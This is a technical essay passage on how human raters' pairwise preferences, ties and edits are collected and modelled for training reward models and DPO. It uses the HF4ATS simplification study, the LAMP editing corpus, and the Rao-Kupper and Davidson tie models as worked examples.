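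The much larger German study shows a clear bias toward the right-hand text. Two simplifications appeared side by side in random order, so raters should have chosen each side about half the time. Raters with intellectual disabilities chose the left-hand text in only 36.65% of cases, as would happen if they had clicked on the right-hand text without comparing in 27% of cases and split their other choices evenly. The experts chose the left-hand text in 47.44% of cases, which corresponds to clicking without comparing in 5% of cases. With about 3,000 labels per group, chance alone would rarely produce even the experts' smaller deviation from half.

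Random order stops this habit from favouring one system over another, but it doesn't correct individual labels. If raters ignore the text in 27% of comparisons, they pick the wrong rewrite in about half of those, so 13% or 14% of all labels are wrong. The usual reward model scores each rewrite separately, without its position as an input, so it can't correct for position and is trained on the wrong labels as if they were real preferences. A developer can detect the problem by showing some pairs a second time with the sides swapped.

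### Which answers the rater can give

In a forced choice, a rater who can't decide still has to name a winner. This does little harm when many raters judge each pair, because their guesses split evenly and the estimated gap between the texts stays near 0. But if only one rater judges a pair, a guess is recorded in the training data as if it were a firm preference. Gao and colleagues used forced choice and report that their raters with disabilities sometimes struggled when both texts were similar or equally suitable.

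Chakrabarty and colleagues object to forced choice for a different reason. They argue that when both outputs are bad, making raters choose between them doesn't improve alignment. A middle option such as "about the same" spares an undecided rater from guessing, but it doesn't show whether both rewrites are good or both are poor, and raters may mean several other things by it.

| Answers on offer | A rater who slightly prefers A | A rater who can't decide between two good rewrites | A rater who finds both equally poor |
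|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A or B, by guessing | A or B, by guessing |
| A, about the same, or B | A or "about the same" | "About the same" | "About the same" |
| Five grades, from "A much better" to "B much better" | "A slightly better" | Middle grade | Middle grade |
| Each rewrite acceptable or not | Probably the same answer for both | Both acceptable | Both unacceptable |

Graded answers show how strongly a rater prefers one text, which a forced choice does not. The grades are comparable only if raters use them the same way, and one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Developers can also get a grade by having raters score each text separately and subtracting one score from the other.

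Chakrabarty and colleagues used data of this indirect kind, in which an expert scored a paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing it. They trained one set of models only to pick the better paragraph, another only to predict the scores, and a third to do both. ModernBERT, a language model built for analysing text, reached an accuracy of 67.7% on a benchmark of writing quality when trained on choices, 73.4% when trained on scores and 74.3% when trained on both. The much larger Llama 3.1 reached 57.6% with choices, 47.9% with scores and 60.6% with both. Both models did best with the two kinds of label together, but scores alone were better than choices alone only for ModernBERT.

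Gao and colleagues propose that raters who find comparison tiring judge one text at a time as desirable or undesirable. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a training method related to DPO, can use such labels directly. Raters read half as much for each judgment and can reject both rewrites when both are bad, but they can't record which of two acceptable rewrites they prefer. A system needs those preferences once most of its rewrites are acceptable. Gao and colleagues left testing this idea to later work.

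Researchers may also discard some raters' answers after collecting them. Chakrabarty and colleagues took part of their benchmark from LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, and kept only the votes in which a visitor picked a winner. Accuracy on this part therefore covers only pairs where the visitor preferred one answer.

### Who judges: the HF4ATS study

Developers often ask experts to judge text on behalf of the people who will read it. In HF4ATS, a dataset by Gao and colleagues, both groups judged the same pairs of single-sentence simplifications, which gives a rare opportunity to compare their choices. The dataset is also one of the few public collections of human choices between rewrites.

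The intended readers were 15 people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities, with an average age of 27.4. They worked on tablets in supervised sessions, after a coordinator had read the instructions aloud and demonstrated the task. The experts were four native German speakers trained in text simplification, who received written instructions and a video. Each screen showed two simplifications, each with a button below it labelled "I understand this text better", and there was no button for a tie. The chosen text turned green, and raters could go back to earlier pairs.

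The final training and test data cover 3,009 pairs, each judged once by each group, for a total of 6,018 labels. To measure consistency, Gao and colleagues also gave each rater about 40 to 45 pairs that the rater had already judged, and a similar number that other members of the group also judged.

When readers judged the same pair again, their choices were barely more consistent than chance. Cohen's kappa measures this consistency, with 1 meaning perfect and 0 meaning chance. Among the ten readers with enough data, kappa ranged from −0.045 to 0.300 and averaged 0.07. Someone guessing on 40 repeated pairs would often score between −0.15 and 0.15, so most of these readers can't be distinguished from guessers. The four experts were more consistent, scoring 0.376, 0.420, 0.745 and 0.755.

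Agreement within the groups followed the same pattern. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for several raters, was between −0.016 and 0.019 for the readers, depending on which model had produced the pair, and between 0.248 and 0.536 for the experts. Even trained people answering the same simple question disagreed on many pairs.

Gao and colleagues examined agreement between the groups indirectly, by training models on the experts' choices and testing them on the choices of the four most self-consistent readers. Accuracy was around 50%. Experts and these readers may want different things, but the readers' choices were so inconsistent that a model of their own tastes might not have done much better.

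In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to simplify German, then used DPO to train one copy of each on the readers' choices and another on the experts'. They measured pairwise accuracy on about 300 held-out pairs per group. The four most self-consistent readers then compared 50 outputs of each model trained on readers' choices with outputs of the same model before DPO, and the four experts did the same for the models trained on experts' choices. The table averages the results over each group's four judges.

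| Model | Readers: pairwise accuracy | Readers: DPO output preferred | Experts: pairwise accuracy | Experts: DPO output preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo-Llama | 52.1% | 44.5% | 61.2% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 | 51.5% | 39.5% | 61.0% | 50% |
| LeoLM-Mistral | 43.8% | 47% | 61.2% | 55% |

Models trained on the readers' choices predicted new choices no better than guessing, and three of the four readers leaned towards the versions from before DPO. The models learned something from the experts' choices, but only DiscoLeo-Llama's improvement was statistically significant when all four experts' votes counted. LeoLM-Mistral's became significant when Gao and colleagues left out one expert who preferred the earlier version of every model. She was one of the two experts who could see the source text, but the other preferred the DPO versions, so seeing the source doesn't alone explain her choices.

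Before DPO, the models' outputs scored between 5.9 and 6.5 on a readability scale from 4 (very simple) to 15 (very complex). DPO on the experts' choices lowered the scores to between 4.0 and 4.8, while DPO on the readers' choices changed them only slightly. The outputs of all six models also moved further in meaning from professional simplifications of the same sentences, according to an automatic measure. Raters had chosen the text they understood better, mostly without seeing the source, and choosing on that basis does not directly reward keeping the content.

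Gao and colleagues then trained only on the choices of the most self-consistent raters. Accuracy rose for four of the six models (in one case from 43.8% to 57.8%), stayed level for one and fell for one. They take this as evidence that DPO's success depends on rater consistency. But they also tested these models on the same raters' choices, and consistent people are easier to predict, so the gain may come partly from an easier test.

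The study can't show why the readers' choices were so unstable. Gao and colleagues mention differing preferences, a lack of training and difficulty with the task as possible reasons. The readers' strong tendency to choose the right-hand text suggests that difficulty with the task affected at least some of the labels. If so, an easier way of answering might recover preferences that this interface missed, and it would be too early to conclude that experts should choose for these readers.

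### Preferences inferred from edits

A developer can also get preference pairs from edits, without asking anyone to compare. When an editor revises a draft, the revised text counts as preferred and the draft as rejected. Suppose an editor changes rewrite A to "Please be advised that the meeting will now take place on Thursday, as Ana's flight was cancelled." The edit adds only the reason, so the pair shows what the editor thought was missing, which a choice between A and B could not show.

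LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished) is a corpus of such pairs. The same three researchers first described it in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024). At that point, 18 writers had edited 1,057 paragraphs by three language models, making about eight edits in each. The version that Chakrabarty and colleagues later used has 1,282 pairs, each with an AI draft and an expert's edit of it. The paragraphs are fiction and non-fiction of 150 to 400 words. In one example, an editor cut phrases such as "drumming out a rhythm" from a paragraph about a rainstorm, and its quality score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

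Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their writing-quality reward models on 1,000 of these pairs. The best is the ModernBERT model that learned from both choices and scores. One part of it predicts a paragraph's score, using a squared-error loss, and another predicts which of two paragraphs is better. The model doesn't use the Bradley-Terry loss. The benchmark's 4,729 comparisons come from five collections of writing.

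| Test set | What it compares | Reward model | Detector of AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published authors and AI imitations | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | Magazine stories and AI stories | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP test set | AI drafts, AI edits and human edits | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Published authors and student imitations | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | Chatbots' creative writing | 51.0% | 48.4% |
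| Average | | 74.3% | 65.0% |

The reward model averaged 74.3%, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. But nobody judged the pairs in Synthetic Mirror or Style Mimic, where the published author's text is assumed to be better. On the three sets with human judgments, its average is 68.1%. The result on the LAMP test set is the most reassuring, because the reward model scored 16 points higher than the detector there and so must have learned more than how to spot AI text.

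On LM Arena votes, the reward model did no better than guessing. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that votes from the public are noisier than those of experts. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since o3 predicted 59.6% of the same votes. The reward model learned the preferences of professional editors, which may not predict what the public likes.

The group also tested whether the reward model could select better edits. A language model trained on LAMP produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts, and the researchers discarded those that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit, with three writers ranking each set. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26. The writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of all pairs in these rankings, and on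 72.2% of the pairs whose scores differed by more than a point.

These rankings also bear on the assumption that an edited text is better than its original. A randomly chosen edit by a language model did only slightly better than the draft, even after the reward model had filtered out the apparent failures. Experts' edits are presumably better. Still, when Subbiah and colleagues asked people to compare original sentences with a language model's rewrites, people preferred the original 23% of the time, so assuming that every rewrite was preferred would have mislabeled nearly a quarter of the pairs.

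In a record of edits, the edited text always counts as the better one, so the data contain no ties and no raters who preferred the draft. The LAMP scores give some measure of preference strength, but they come from the editing process, and a writer who has just made eight changes to a paragraph is unlikely to judge that they made it worse. The pairs also never compare two good alternatives, such as two editors' versions of the same draft.

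Edits meant to improve the writing may also change or remove the source's content. Of the 8,035 edits in the first version of LAMP, about 1,570 were deletions, and 30% of the rest changed the meaning, according to an automatic similarity measure. Together these make up about 44% of all edits. Such changes are acceptable in a short story, where the writer may improve the plot as well as the prose, but in a meeting notice they could train a reward model to favor rewrites that leave out the reason. A developer training a rewriting system on edits therefore has to check them against the source and show at least a sample of the pairs to other raters, in random order and without saying which version is the edit.

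## What an undecided rating means

An edit always indicates a preferred version, but a rater who compares two rewrites may answer "about the same", and she may do so for at least five different reasons.

An undecided rater may find the two rewrites equally good. This would be reasonable if one were "The meeting has been moved to Thursday, as Ana's flight was cancelled" and the other only changed "as" to "because".

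A rater may also be undecided because each rewrite is better on a different criterion and she can't weigh the two criteria against each other. For example, rewrite A is more formal, but rewrite B keeps the reason. A rater who can't choose between them sees two clear differences, which is nearly the opposite of finding them the same.

A rater who marks a pair undecided may think both rewrites are unacceptable. For example, one rewrite might be "The meeting has been cancelled, as Ana's flight was moved to Thursday" and the other "Hi all, meeting's on Thursday now, Ana's flight got cancelled". The first mixes up what happened to the meeting and the flight, and the second is less formal than the source. The rater may think one is worse but still not want to endorse the other.

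A rater may also be undecided because she lacks the knowledge to judge. Suppose the task is to rewrite in plain English a lease clause that makes the tenants "jointly and severally liable for the rent". One rewrite is "The landlord can ask any one of you for the whole rent" and the other is "Each of you owes only an equal share of the rent". Only the first is correct, but a rater who doesn't know the legal phrase can't tell which one is.

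Finally, the rater may have chosen "undecided" because she didn't try to compare the texts. For example, if only one of two shortened versions of a long complaint keeps the demand for a refund in the last paragraph, a rater who reads just the opening lines of each will miss that difference.

An undecided rating indicates a reward gap of about 0 only when the rater finds the rewrites equally good. In the lease example, the gap is large, and a lawyer would know at once which rewrite is better. A rater who rejects both rewrites is judging their absolute quality, which pairwise data can't record.

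### Correcting a comma

Philosophers of value have a test for telling equality from other kinds of indecision. Suppose a rater can't choose between rewrites A and B, and A has a stray comma, "Please be advised, that the meeting will now take place on Thursday". The developer deletes the comma to make a slightly better version, A+, and asks her to compare A+ with B. If she found A and B equally good, she should now choose A+, because A+ is better than A, which was as good as B. If she is still undecided, she did not find A and B equally good.

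The test is based on the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at the argument in 1954, R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. All three were writing about preferences. Joseph Raz applied the idea to value in 1986, using the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Chang (2002) argued in *The possibility of parity* that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

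The main reply is that the judgment is only vague. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, where one of the three ordinary relations holds but it is indeterminate which. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objected that the argument doesn't distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from true incomparability. John Broome argued further that vagueness rules out incomparability, but he relied on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. Another reply is that one option is better and the person doesn't know which.

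On either reply, an undecided rater has not judged the options exactly equal, and that is what matters for a label. The choice between the replies does affect what a developer should try next. If the rater is uncertain because she lacks information, explaining the legal phrase or telling her who will read the notice may help her choose. If she has that information and still can't choose, further explanation probably won't help.

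Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, made a different objection, that one needs an independent reason to keep transitivity while giving up completeness, as the argument does. Transitivity here means that anything better than A is also better than whatever equals A. Completeness means that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. With raters, transitivity can fail simply because a difference is too small to notice. A rater may see the comma when A and A+ are side by side but overlook it when she compares A+ with the very different B. The developer should therefore check that she prefers A+ to A, and then repeat the test with larger improvements.

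Economists have run a test close to this larger one, using money. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), an overview, describes an experiment in which people could set the probability of receiving each of two options. When the choice was between a sure amount and an even chance of $20 or nothing, people on average wanted to randomise for every sure amount between $5.30 and $12. Someone who found a sure $8 exactly as good as the gamble should have chosen a sure $9 outright. But some people may simply like to hedge, so the width of this range doesn't measure indecision alone.

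In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) found that about half of their subjects behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts, and that neither mistakes nor differences too small to notice explained the pattern. Gerasimou (2021) also separated indifference from indecision in an experiment, and argues that allowing for both helps recover people's stable preferences. The subjects in these studies weren't judging text, but their behaviour makes it risky to treat every undecided answer as a judgement that two texts are equally good.

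The comma test also shows a limit of the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 95% of raters prefer A+ to A, which gives a score gap of 2.94, and raters split evenly between A and B, which gives a gap of 0. The gap between A+ and B must then be 2.94, so the model predicts that 95% will choose A+ over B. If raters still split about evenly, no set of scores can fit all three results. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each output's single score with a list of numbers and calculates the gap between two outputs from their lists. With long enough lists, this model can represent any pattern of gaps, including this one. It can learn the pattern only if the training data contain such comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues designed it mainly for circular preferences.

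A second "about the same" leaves four possible explanations, which need other checks.

| Why the rater was undecided | Likely answer after the correction | What would identify the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Chooses A+ | The correction itself |
| Each wins on a different criterion | Still undecided | Separate questions about formality and content |
| Both unacceptable | Still undecided | An answer that rejects both |
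| Lacks the knowledge to judge | Usually still undecided | A "cannot judge" answer, or an expert's rating |
| Did not try | Whatever is quickest | Reading times, and planted pairs with an obvious winner |

### "Both good" and "both bad"

Some developers separate these states by offering more than one undecided answer. *Reinforced Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) did this when evaluating systems that rewrite a question so that it makes sense outside its conversation. For example, "What happened after he was fired?" becomes "What happened after Aynsley Dunbar was fired?" The ratings were used to compare finished systems, not to train a reward model.

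The new system was trained by reinforcement learning, with a question-answering model's confidence in its answer as the reward. Annotators compared its rewrites with those of an earlier model, trained only on human rewrites, and with the human rewrites themselves. They saw the conversation, the supporting document and the original question, along with the two rewrites, unlabelled and in random order. They were asked which rewrite contained more accurate context and detail from the conversation.

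| Answer | New system against earlier model | New system against people |
|---|---|---|
| New system better | 121 | 105 |
| New system worse | 39 | 58 |
| Both good | 28 | 33 |
| Both bad | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

(Chen and colleagues print 18.5% for the 33 "both good" answers, but 33 of 200 is 16.5%. The printed figure matches the two undecided answers taken together.)

With a single tie button, the two comparisons would have produced similar numbers of ties, 40 and 37. With separate answers, raters marked both rewrites as bad in 30% of the undecided cases against the earlier model, but in only 11% of those against people. The counts are small, but the difference is expected, since human rewrites are less often wrong. In one of the paper's examples, about the baseball player Red Schoendienst, the two models named him "Ernie" and "Don". If a developer recorded that pair as a plain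 tie, the data would not show that both systems had failed.

Chen and colleagues collected two judgments per pair, added more if the two differed, and took the majority answer. All the annotators agreed on 48% of the samples, so about half of the answers in the table had at least one dissenter. Overall agreement was around 80%, which is consistent with most disagreements ending two to one, because 48% plus two-thirds of the other 52% is 83%. A dissenter may have preferred the other rewrite or merely thought both were good, and the published totals don't separate these cases.

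For their significance test, Chen and colleagues gave both systems a score of 0 whenever the answer was "both good" or "both bad". That makes sense for finding out which system wins more often, but it discards the distinction that the extra button recorded. Of the five states, only the rejection of both rewrites had its own button. Annotators who didn't know enough to judge had no way to say so, and "both good" could mean that the rewrites were equally good or that they had different strengths.

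### Raters who often say "tie"

How often a rater is undecided depends on the rater as well as on the pair. The clearest figures come from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studied paintings rather than text. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three types of painting, compared pairs on composition, colour and three other qualities. For each quality, they chose A, B or a tie. They made 45,900 judgments in total, an average of 3,060 each.

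Tie rates ranged from 0%, for an expert who named a winner every time, to 25.7%, for one who declared nearly 800 ties. This range covers all three panels, each with five experts judging a different type of painting. Experts on the same panel judged the same pairs, so differences between their tie rates can't come from some of them having harder pairs.

Experts with higher tie rates also agreed less with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. If so, that favours forced choice, which might reveal preferences that ties conceal. The lower agreement could also be an effect of the measure, which compares rankings. An expert who declares many ties provides fewer wins and losses to build a ranking from, so the ranking may be less exact even if every tie is justified. Experts who weigh the criteria unusually might also both disagree with the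 others and find more pairs hard to decide. Zhao and colleagues don't give the size of the correlation, and 15 experts are too few to separate these explanations.

Some raters may be habitually more willing than others to declare a tie. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave people the same choice 20 times at once, in games and in individual decisions. Some people varied their answers in every kind of task, and those who did so in one were more likely to do so in another. If declaring ties is a similar habit, a tie from someone who rarely declares one is better evidence of a close pair than a tie from someone who declares one for a quarter of all pairs. A formula that assumes everyone has the same threshold for a tie averages over these habits, so developers should at least record who gave each answer.

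### The case for forced choice

Each step in the argument for leaving out the middle option needs checking. The argument is that the option gives raters an easy way to avoid thinking, and that without it they would try harder, then guess if they still couldn't decide. Their guesses would fall on each side equally often and cancel out over many comparisons, so the developer would get more effort from raters and lose nothing.

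Raters may choose a tie to save effort, particularly if they earn a fixed amount per comparison, because it is quick and seldom plainly wrong. But removing the tie button doesn't make a hurried rater read the texts. The readers with intellectual disabilities in the German simplification study had no tie button, and they chose the right-hand text far too often. Clicking A and B at random is also harder to detect than answering "about the same" to nearly every pair. Zhao and colleagues guarded against haste more directly by blocking any answer until a pair had been on screen for 10 seconds. Their experts took a median of 21 to 28 seconds per pair, and some still declared many ties.

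People also don't necessarily choose more carefully when they are forced to choose. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) had one group choose among real goods, while another could pay a small cost to defer the choice. The researchers checked whether people contradicted themselves, for instance by picking one item over another from one set and reversing that choice in another set. The *Supplement to “Choice, deferral, and consistency”* (2022) reports that 56% of the 130 people who had to choose never contradicted themselves in this way, compared with 72% of the 215 who could defer (p = 0.003). Some of this difference may arise because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Even so, the remaining choices were reliable, which is mainly what a developer wants. The small cost probably also discouraged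 people from deferring out of laziness.

The wording of the undecided option may also affect how often raters choose it. In one experiment described in Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, people chose "I am not sure what to choose", which gave them one of the two options at random, less than 10% of the time. In another, 53% accepted a free coin flip. The tasks differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but a developer should test the option's label before concluding that raters overuse it.

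The idea that undecided people guess has some experimental support. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) reports an experiment in which people chose between lotteries. In one part, they answered each question three times in a row, knowing in advance that it would be repeated. Even so, 71% of the participants gave different answers to the same question, almost always on hard questions where neither lottery was clearly better. Of those who changed their answers, 79% said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. On some questions people could also pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once.

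The hard questions were not always those with the closest expected values, and differences in expected utility were poor predictors of which answers would change. An even split can therefore mean that the options are nearly equal or that they are hard to compare.

Economists disagree about how much of this behaviour reflects true indecision. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, trace deliberate randomisation to indifference, hedging and an inability to rank the options. In a working paper, Adeney finds that ordinary noise in people's choices explains most mixing and that incomplete preferences explain little. Agranov and Ortoleva concede that their data can't rule out tastes that change between repetitions.

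It is also unclear how far these results apply to raters. Someone choosing between lotteries bears the risk and may want to spread it, but a rater gains nothing by picking the formal notice once and the complete notice the next time. In another experiment from the overview, about a third of participants randomised when dividing money between themselves and another person, but only 6% did so when both options were goods for themselves. Deliberate randomisation may therefore be less common among raters than among people choosing between lotteries.

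Undecided raters who don't choose at random may go by whatever is easiest to see, such as length. Suppose 100 raters compare two rewrites, and of the 80 with a real preference, 44 choose A and 36 choose B. If the other 20 split evenly, A wins by 54 to 46. If 15 of them pick B because it is longer, B wins by 51 to 49. Showing the rewrites in random order cancels out a habit of clicking on the right, but not a preference for length, because a rewrite is the same length wherever it appears. A reward model could learn that preference from undecided raters even if no decided rater shared it.

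Guesses split evenly between two rewrites don't change which one is ahead on average, but they shrink its lead. If 90% of decided raters choose A, the log-odds gap is 2.20. If a fifth of all raters are undecided and guess, A's share falls to 82% and the gap to 1.52. Shrinking the gap is sensible if those raters found the rewrites equally good, but a mistake if they didn't understand the text or didn't read it, because then their guesses carry no information about the rewrites.

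Guessing also increases the number of ratings a developer needs. Let g be the share of undecided raters. For two rewrites that are close in quality, forced choice needs about 1 / (1 − g)² times as many ratings to identify the better one with the same confidence as if everyone could decide. If undecided raters can press a tie button and the developer sets those answers aside, the factor is only 1 / (1 − g). If a fifth of raters are undecided, a comparison that would need 1,000 ratings with everyone decided needs about 1,560 under forced choice and 1,250 with a tie button. The tie button loses this advantage if many of the people who press it have a slight preference, since forced choice would record that preference.

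A developer can ask raters to pick a winner and then say how sure they are, which captures slight preferences without hiding the guesses. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview includes several economic experiments that ask people how strong or certain their preference is as well as what they choose. In one, people's stated confidence was systematically related to how much they randomised. For rewriting, the form would also need options to reject both rewrites and to say "I don't know enough to judge". A rater who isn't trying will answer these questions carelessly too, so the developer still has to include some pairs with an obvious winner.

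## Training on undecided ratings

The Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner, which an undecided rating doesn't provide. A developer can drop undecided ratings, convert them into wins, or switch to a model that assigns them their own probability. This choice affects the learned rewards. Suppose 100 raters compare the two versions of the meeting notice, and 60 choose A, 25 choose B and 15 are undecided. The reward gap that best fits these answers is 0.875 if the developer drops the undecided ratings, and 0.731 if each counts as half a win for A and half a win for B.

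The slope of the loss explains such differences. Let d be A's reward minus B's. The slope is the change in the loss per unit of d, and training moves d in the direction that lowers the loss. When a rater chooses A, the slope is σ(d) − 1, which is always negative, so training raises d. The same slope applies in DPO.

### Dropping undecided ratings

A dropped rating contributes a slope of 0 to the loss at every gap. In the example, only the 85 decided ratings remain, and the best-fitting gap is log(60/25) = 0.875.

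Many developers discard pairs of similar answers. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's DPO training of Llama 3, which used only pairs where one answer was marked "better" or "significantly better".

In an earlier paper, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that people with different political opinions could accept. Each participant rated six candidate statements from 1 to 7, and the researchers turned the six ratings into 15 pairs. They removed every pair with equal ratings, along with all ratings from people who had contradicted themselves when rating the same statements twice. If someone gave the ratings 6, 6, 5, 5, 5 and 3, removing ties would eliminate four pairs and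 keep 11. Six of those 11 pairs differ by a single point, and the standard loss treats them the same as pairs that differ by three. The system did well against its baselines, but the researchers used only this one treatment of ties in training, so the result doesn't show whether it was a good one.

Dropping an undecided rating is right when the rater didn't understand or didn't read the texts, because her answer carries no information about the difference in quality between the two rewrites. If she found the rewrites equally good, dropping her answer discards evidence that the difference is small. This matters most when each pair has only one rater, because the reward model then trains only on pairs with a winner, and training on each of those pairs pushes the scores of its two rewrites further apart.

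### A random winner or a label of 0.5

The developer can also flip a coin and record the winner as if the rater had chosen it. The average loss over many coin flips is

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), with slope σ(d) − ½

which is also the loss for a soft label of 0.5. The slope is positive when A is ahead and negative when B is ahead, so an undecided rating always pulls the gap to zero. At a gap of 2, the loss is 1.127 and the slope 0.381. At a gap of 0, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.693 and the slope is 0.

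A coin flip gives the same slope on average as a label of 0.5, but with a lot of noise. At a gap of 2, the slope is −0.119 if the flip picks A and 0.881 if it picks B. If the developer flips the coin once and stores the result, the network is trained on the same arbitrary winner in every pass through the data and may memorise it. A label of 0.5 avoids this and takes no extra computation.

In the example, the 15 undecided ratings add 7.5 wins to each side, and the gap falls to log(67.5/32.5) = 0.731. Undecided ratings can also be given partial weight. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), which studies chatbot rankings like Chatbot Arena's, describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which ties have their own weight, and a weight of 0 drops them. If the weight multiplies the loss for a 0.5 label, the gap in the example is 0.796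 at a weight of one half.

A label of 0.5 assumes that the rater found the two rewrites equally good. For the lease clause, it would teach the reward model that the correct explanation is no better than the wrong one. It also conflicts with the comma test. Suppose a rater can't decide between A and B, and still can't after the developer corrects a comma in A. Two labels of 0.5 would pull the scores of both versions of A towards the score of B, and therefore towards each other, even if she clearly prefers the corrected version.

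Even when ties are certain to be real, the choice between dropping them and labeling them 0.5 may matter little. *RENEW* (2026) tested both options on models that learn to predict what happens next in three puzzles, including Sokoban. A program labeled each pair of predictions by checking which was closer to the truth, and recorded a tie only when their errors were identical. In Sokoban, including the ties lowered the final error of one training method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised that of another from 0.078 to 0.085. Over five runs each, most differences across the three puzzles were within the margin of error.

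### The Rao-Kupper model

Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that judges declare a tie when they can't perceive a difference. In their model, each rater perceives the gap with some random error and names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α:

P(A) = σ(d − α)

P(B) = σ(−d − α)

P(undecided) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

α is in the same units as the gap. Many papers report θ = e^α instead. When θ = 1, there are no ties and the model is Bradley-Terry. For two equally good rewrites, the probability of a tie is (θ − 1) / (θ + 1).

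In the example, 60% chose A, so d − α = log(60/40) = 0.405. Another 25% chose B, so −d − α = log(25/75) = −1.099. Solving the two equations gives d = 0.752 and α = 0.347, or θ = 1.41.

If this model is correct, dropping the undecided ratings overstates the gap (0.875) and splitting them understates it (0.731). Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the size of the understatement. They assume that raters without a tie button pick a winner at random whenever they would have declared a tie. Forced choice then has the same effect as splitting the ties, and the gap that a Bradley-Terry model learns is

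learned gap = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))]

In the example, the second term is −0.021, which reduces 0.752 to 0.731. The shrinkage cannot exceed log((1 + θ²) / (2θ)), which is 0.059 when θ is 1.41 and 0.956 when θ is 5.

The loss for an undecided rating is −log P(undecided), and its slope with respect to the score gap is P(A) − P(B). Like the 0.5 label, this loss pulls the gap toward zero, but its slope is about twice as large when ties are rare.

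The threshold suits a rater who found the rewrites equally good or nearly so, but not one who can't weigh formality against a missing reason, because she sees two large differences. The standard model also uses one threshold for everyone, although some raters declare ties far more often than others.

### The Davidson model

Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product:

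P(A) = e^(d/2) / S

P(B) = e^(−d/2) / S

P(undecided) = ν / S

where S = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν. The tie parameter ν is 0 when there are no ties. Chen and colleagues write 2ν where these formulas have ν, so their values are half as large.

The odds of A against B are e^d for any value of ν. The Rao-Kupper model lacks this property, which Davidson wanted because it follows from Duncan Luce's choice axiom. In the example, the odds are 60 to 25, so d is again 0.875, and ν is 15 / √(60 × 25) = 0.387.

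The gap is the same as when the developer drops the undecided ratings, because this pair has its own tie parameter, ν. Whatever the gap, ν can be set to match the number of undecided raters exactly, so that number provides no information about the gap. In practice, thousands of pairs share one ν, so the number of undecided raters on a single pair can differ from what ν predicts. When it does, the undecided ratings change the gap.

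The adjustment follows from the slope of the loss for an undecided rating, which is ½(P(A) − P(B)). With all 100 ratings included, the best-fitting gap makes P(A) + ½P(undecided) equal 0.675, the average score if a win for A counts as 1 and an undecided rating as ½. For a fixed ν, the gaps are as follows:

| Shared tie parameter ν | Predicted ties for equally good rewrites | Fitted gap for 60, 25 and 15 |
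|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0% | 0.731 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 0.806 |
| 0.387 | 16% | 0.875 |
| 1 | 33% | 1.102 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.462 |

If ν is 2, the model predicts that half the raters will be undecided about two equally good rewrites. Only 15% were undecided about A and B, which suggests that the two are far apart in quality, so the fitted gap rises to 1.462. If ν is 0.2, 15% is more than the model predicts for any pair, and the fitted gap falls. As ν approaches 0, the gap approaches the value obtained by labeling undecided ratings 0.5.

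A shared Rao-Kupper threshold works similarly. With θ fixed at 5, a value that several studies use, the gap for the example is 1.562 instead of 0.752. Training on these rewards with β = 1, as in the first section, then multiplies the odds of A against B by 4.8 instead of 2.1. A developer should estimate the tie parameter from the raters' answers, because a value taken from another task can double the gap.

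Both models share a weakness with the 0.5 label, which the slopes show.

| Gap | Label of 0.5 | Rao-Kupper, α = 0.347 | Davidson, ν = 0.387 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

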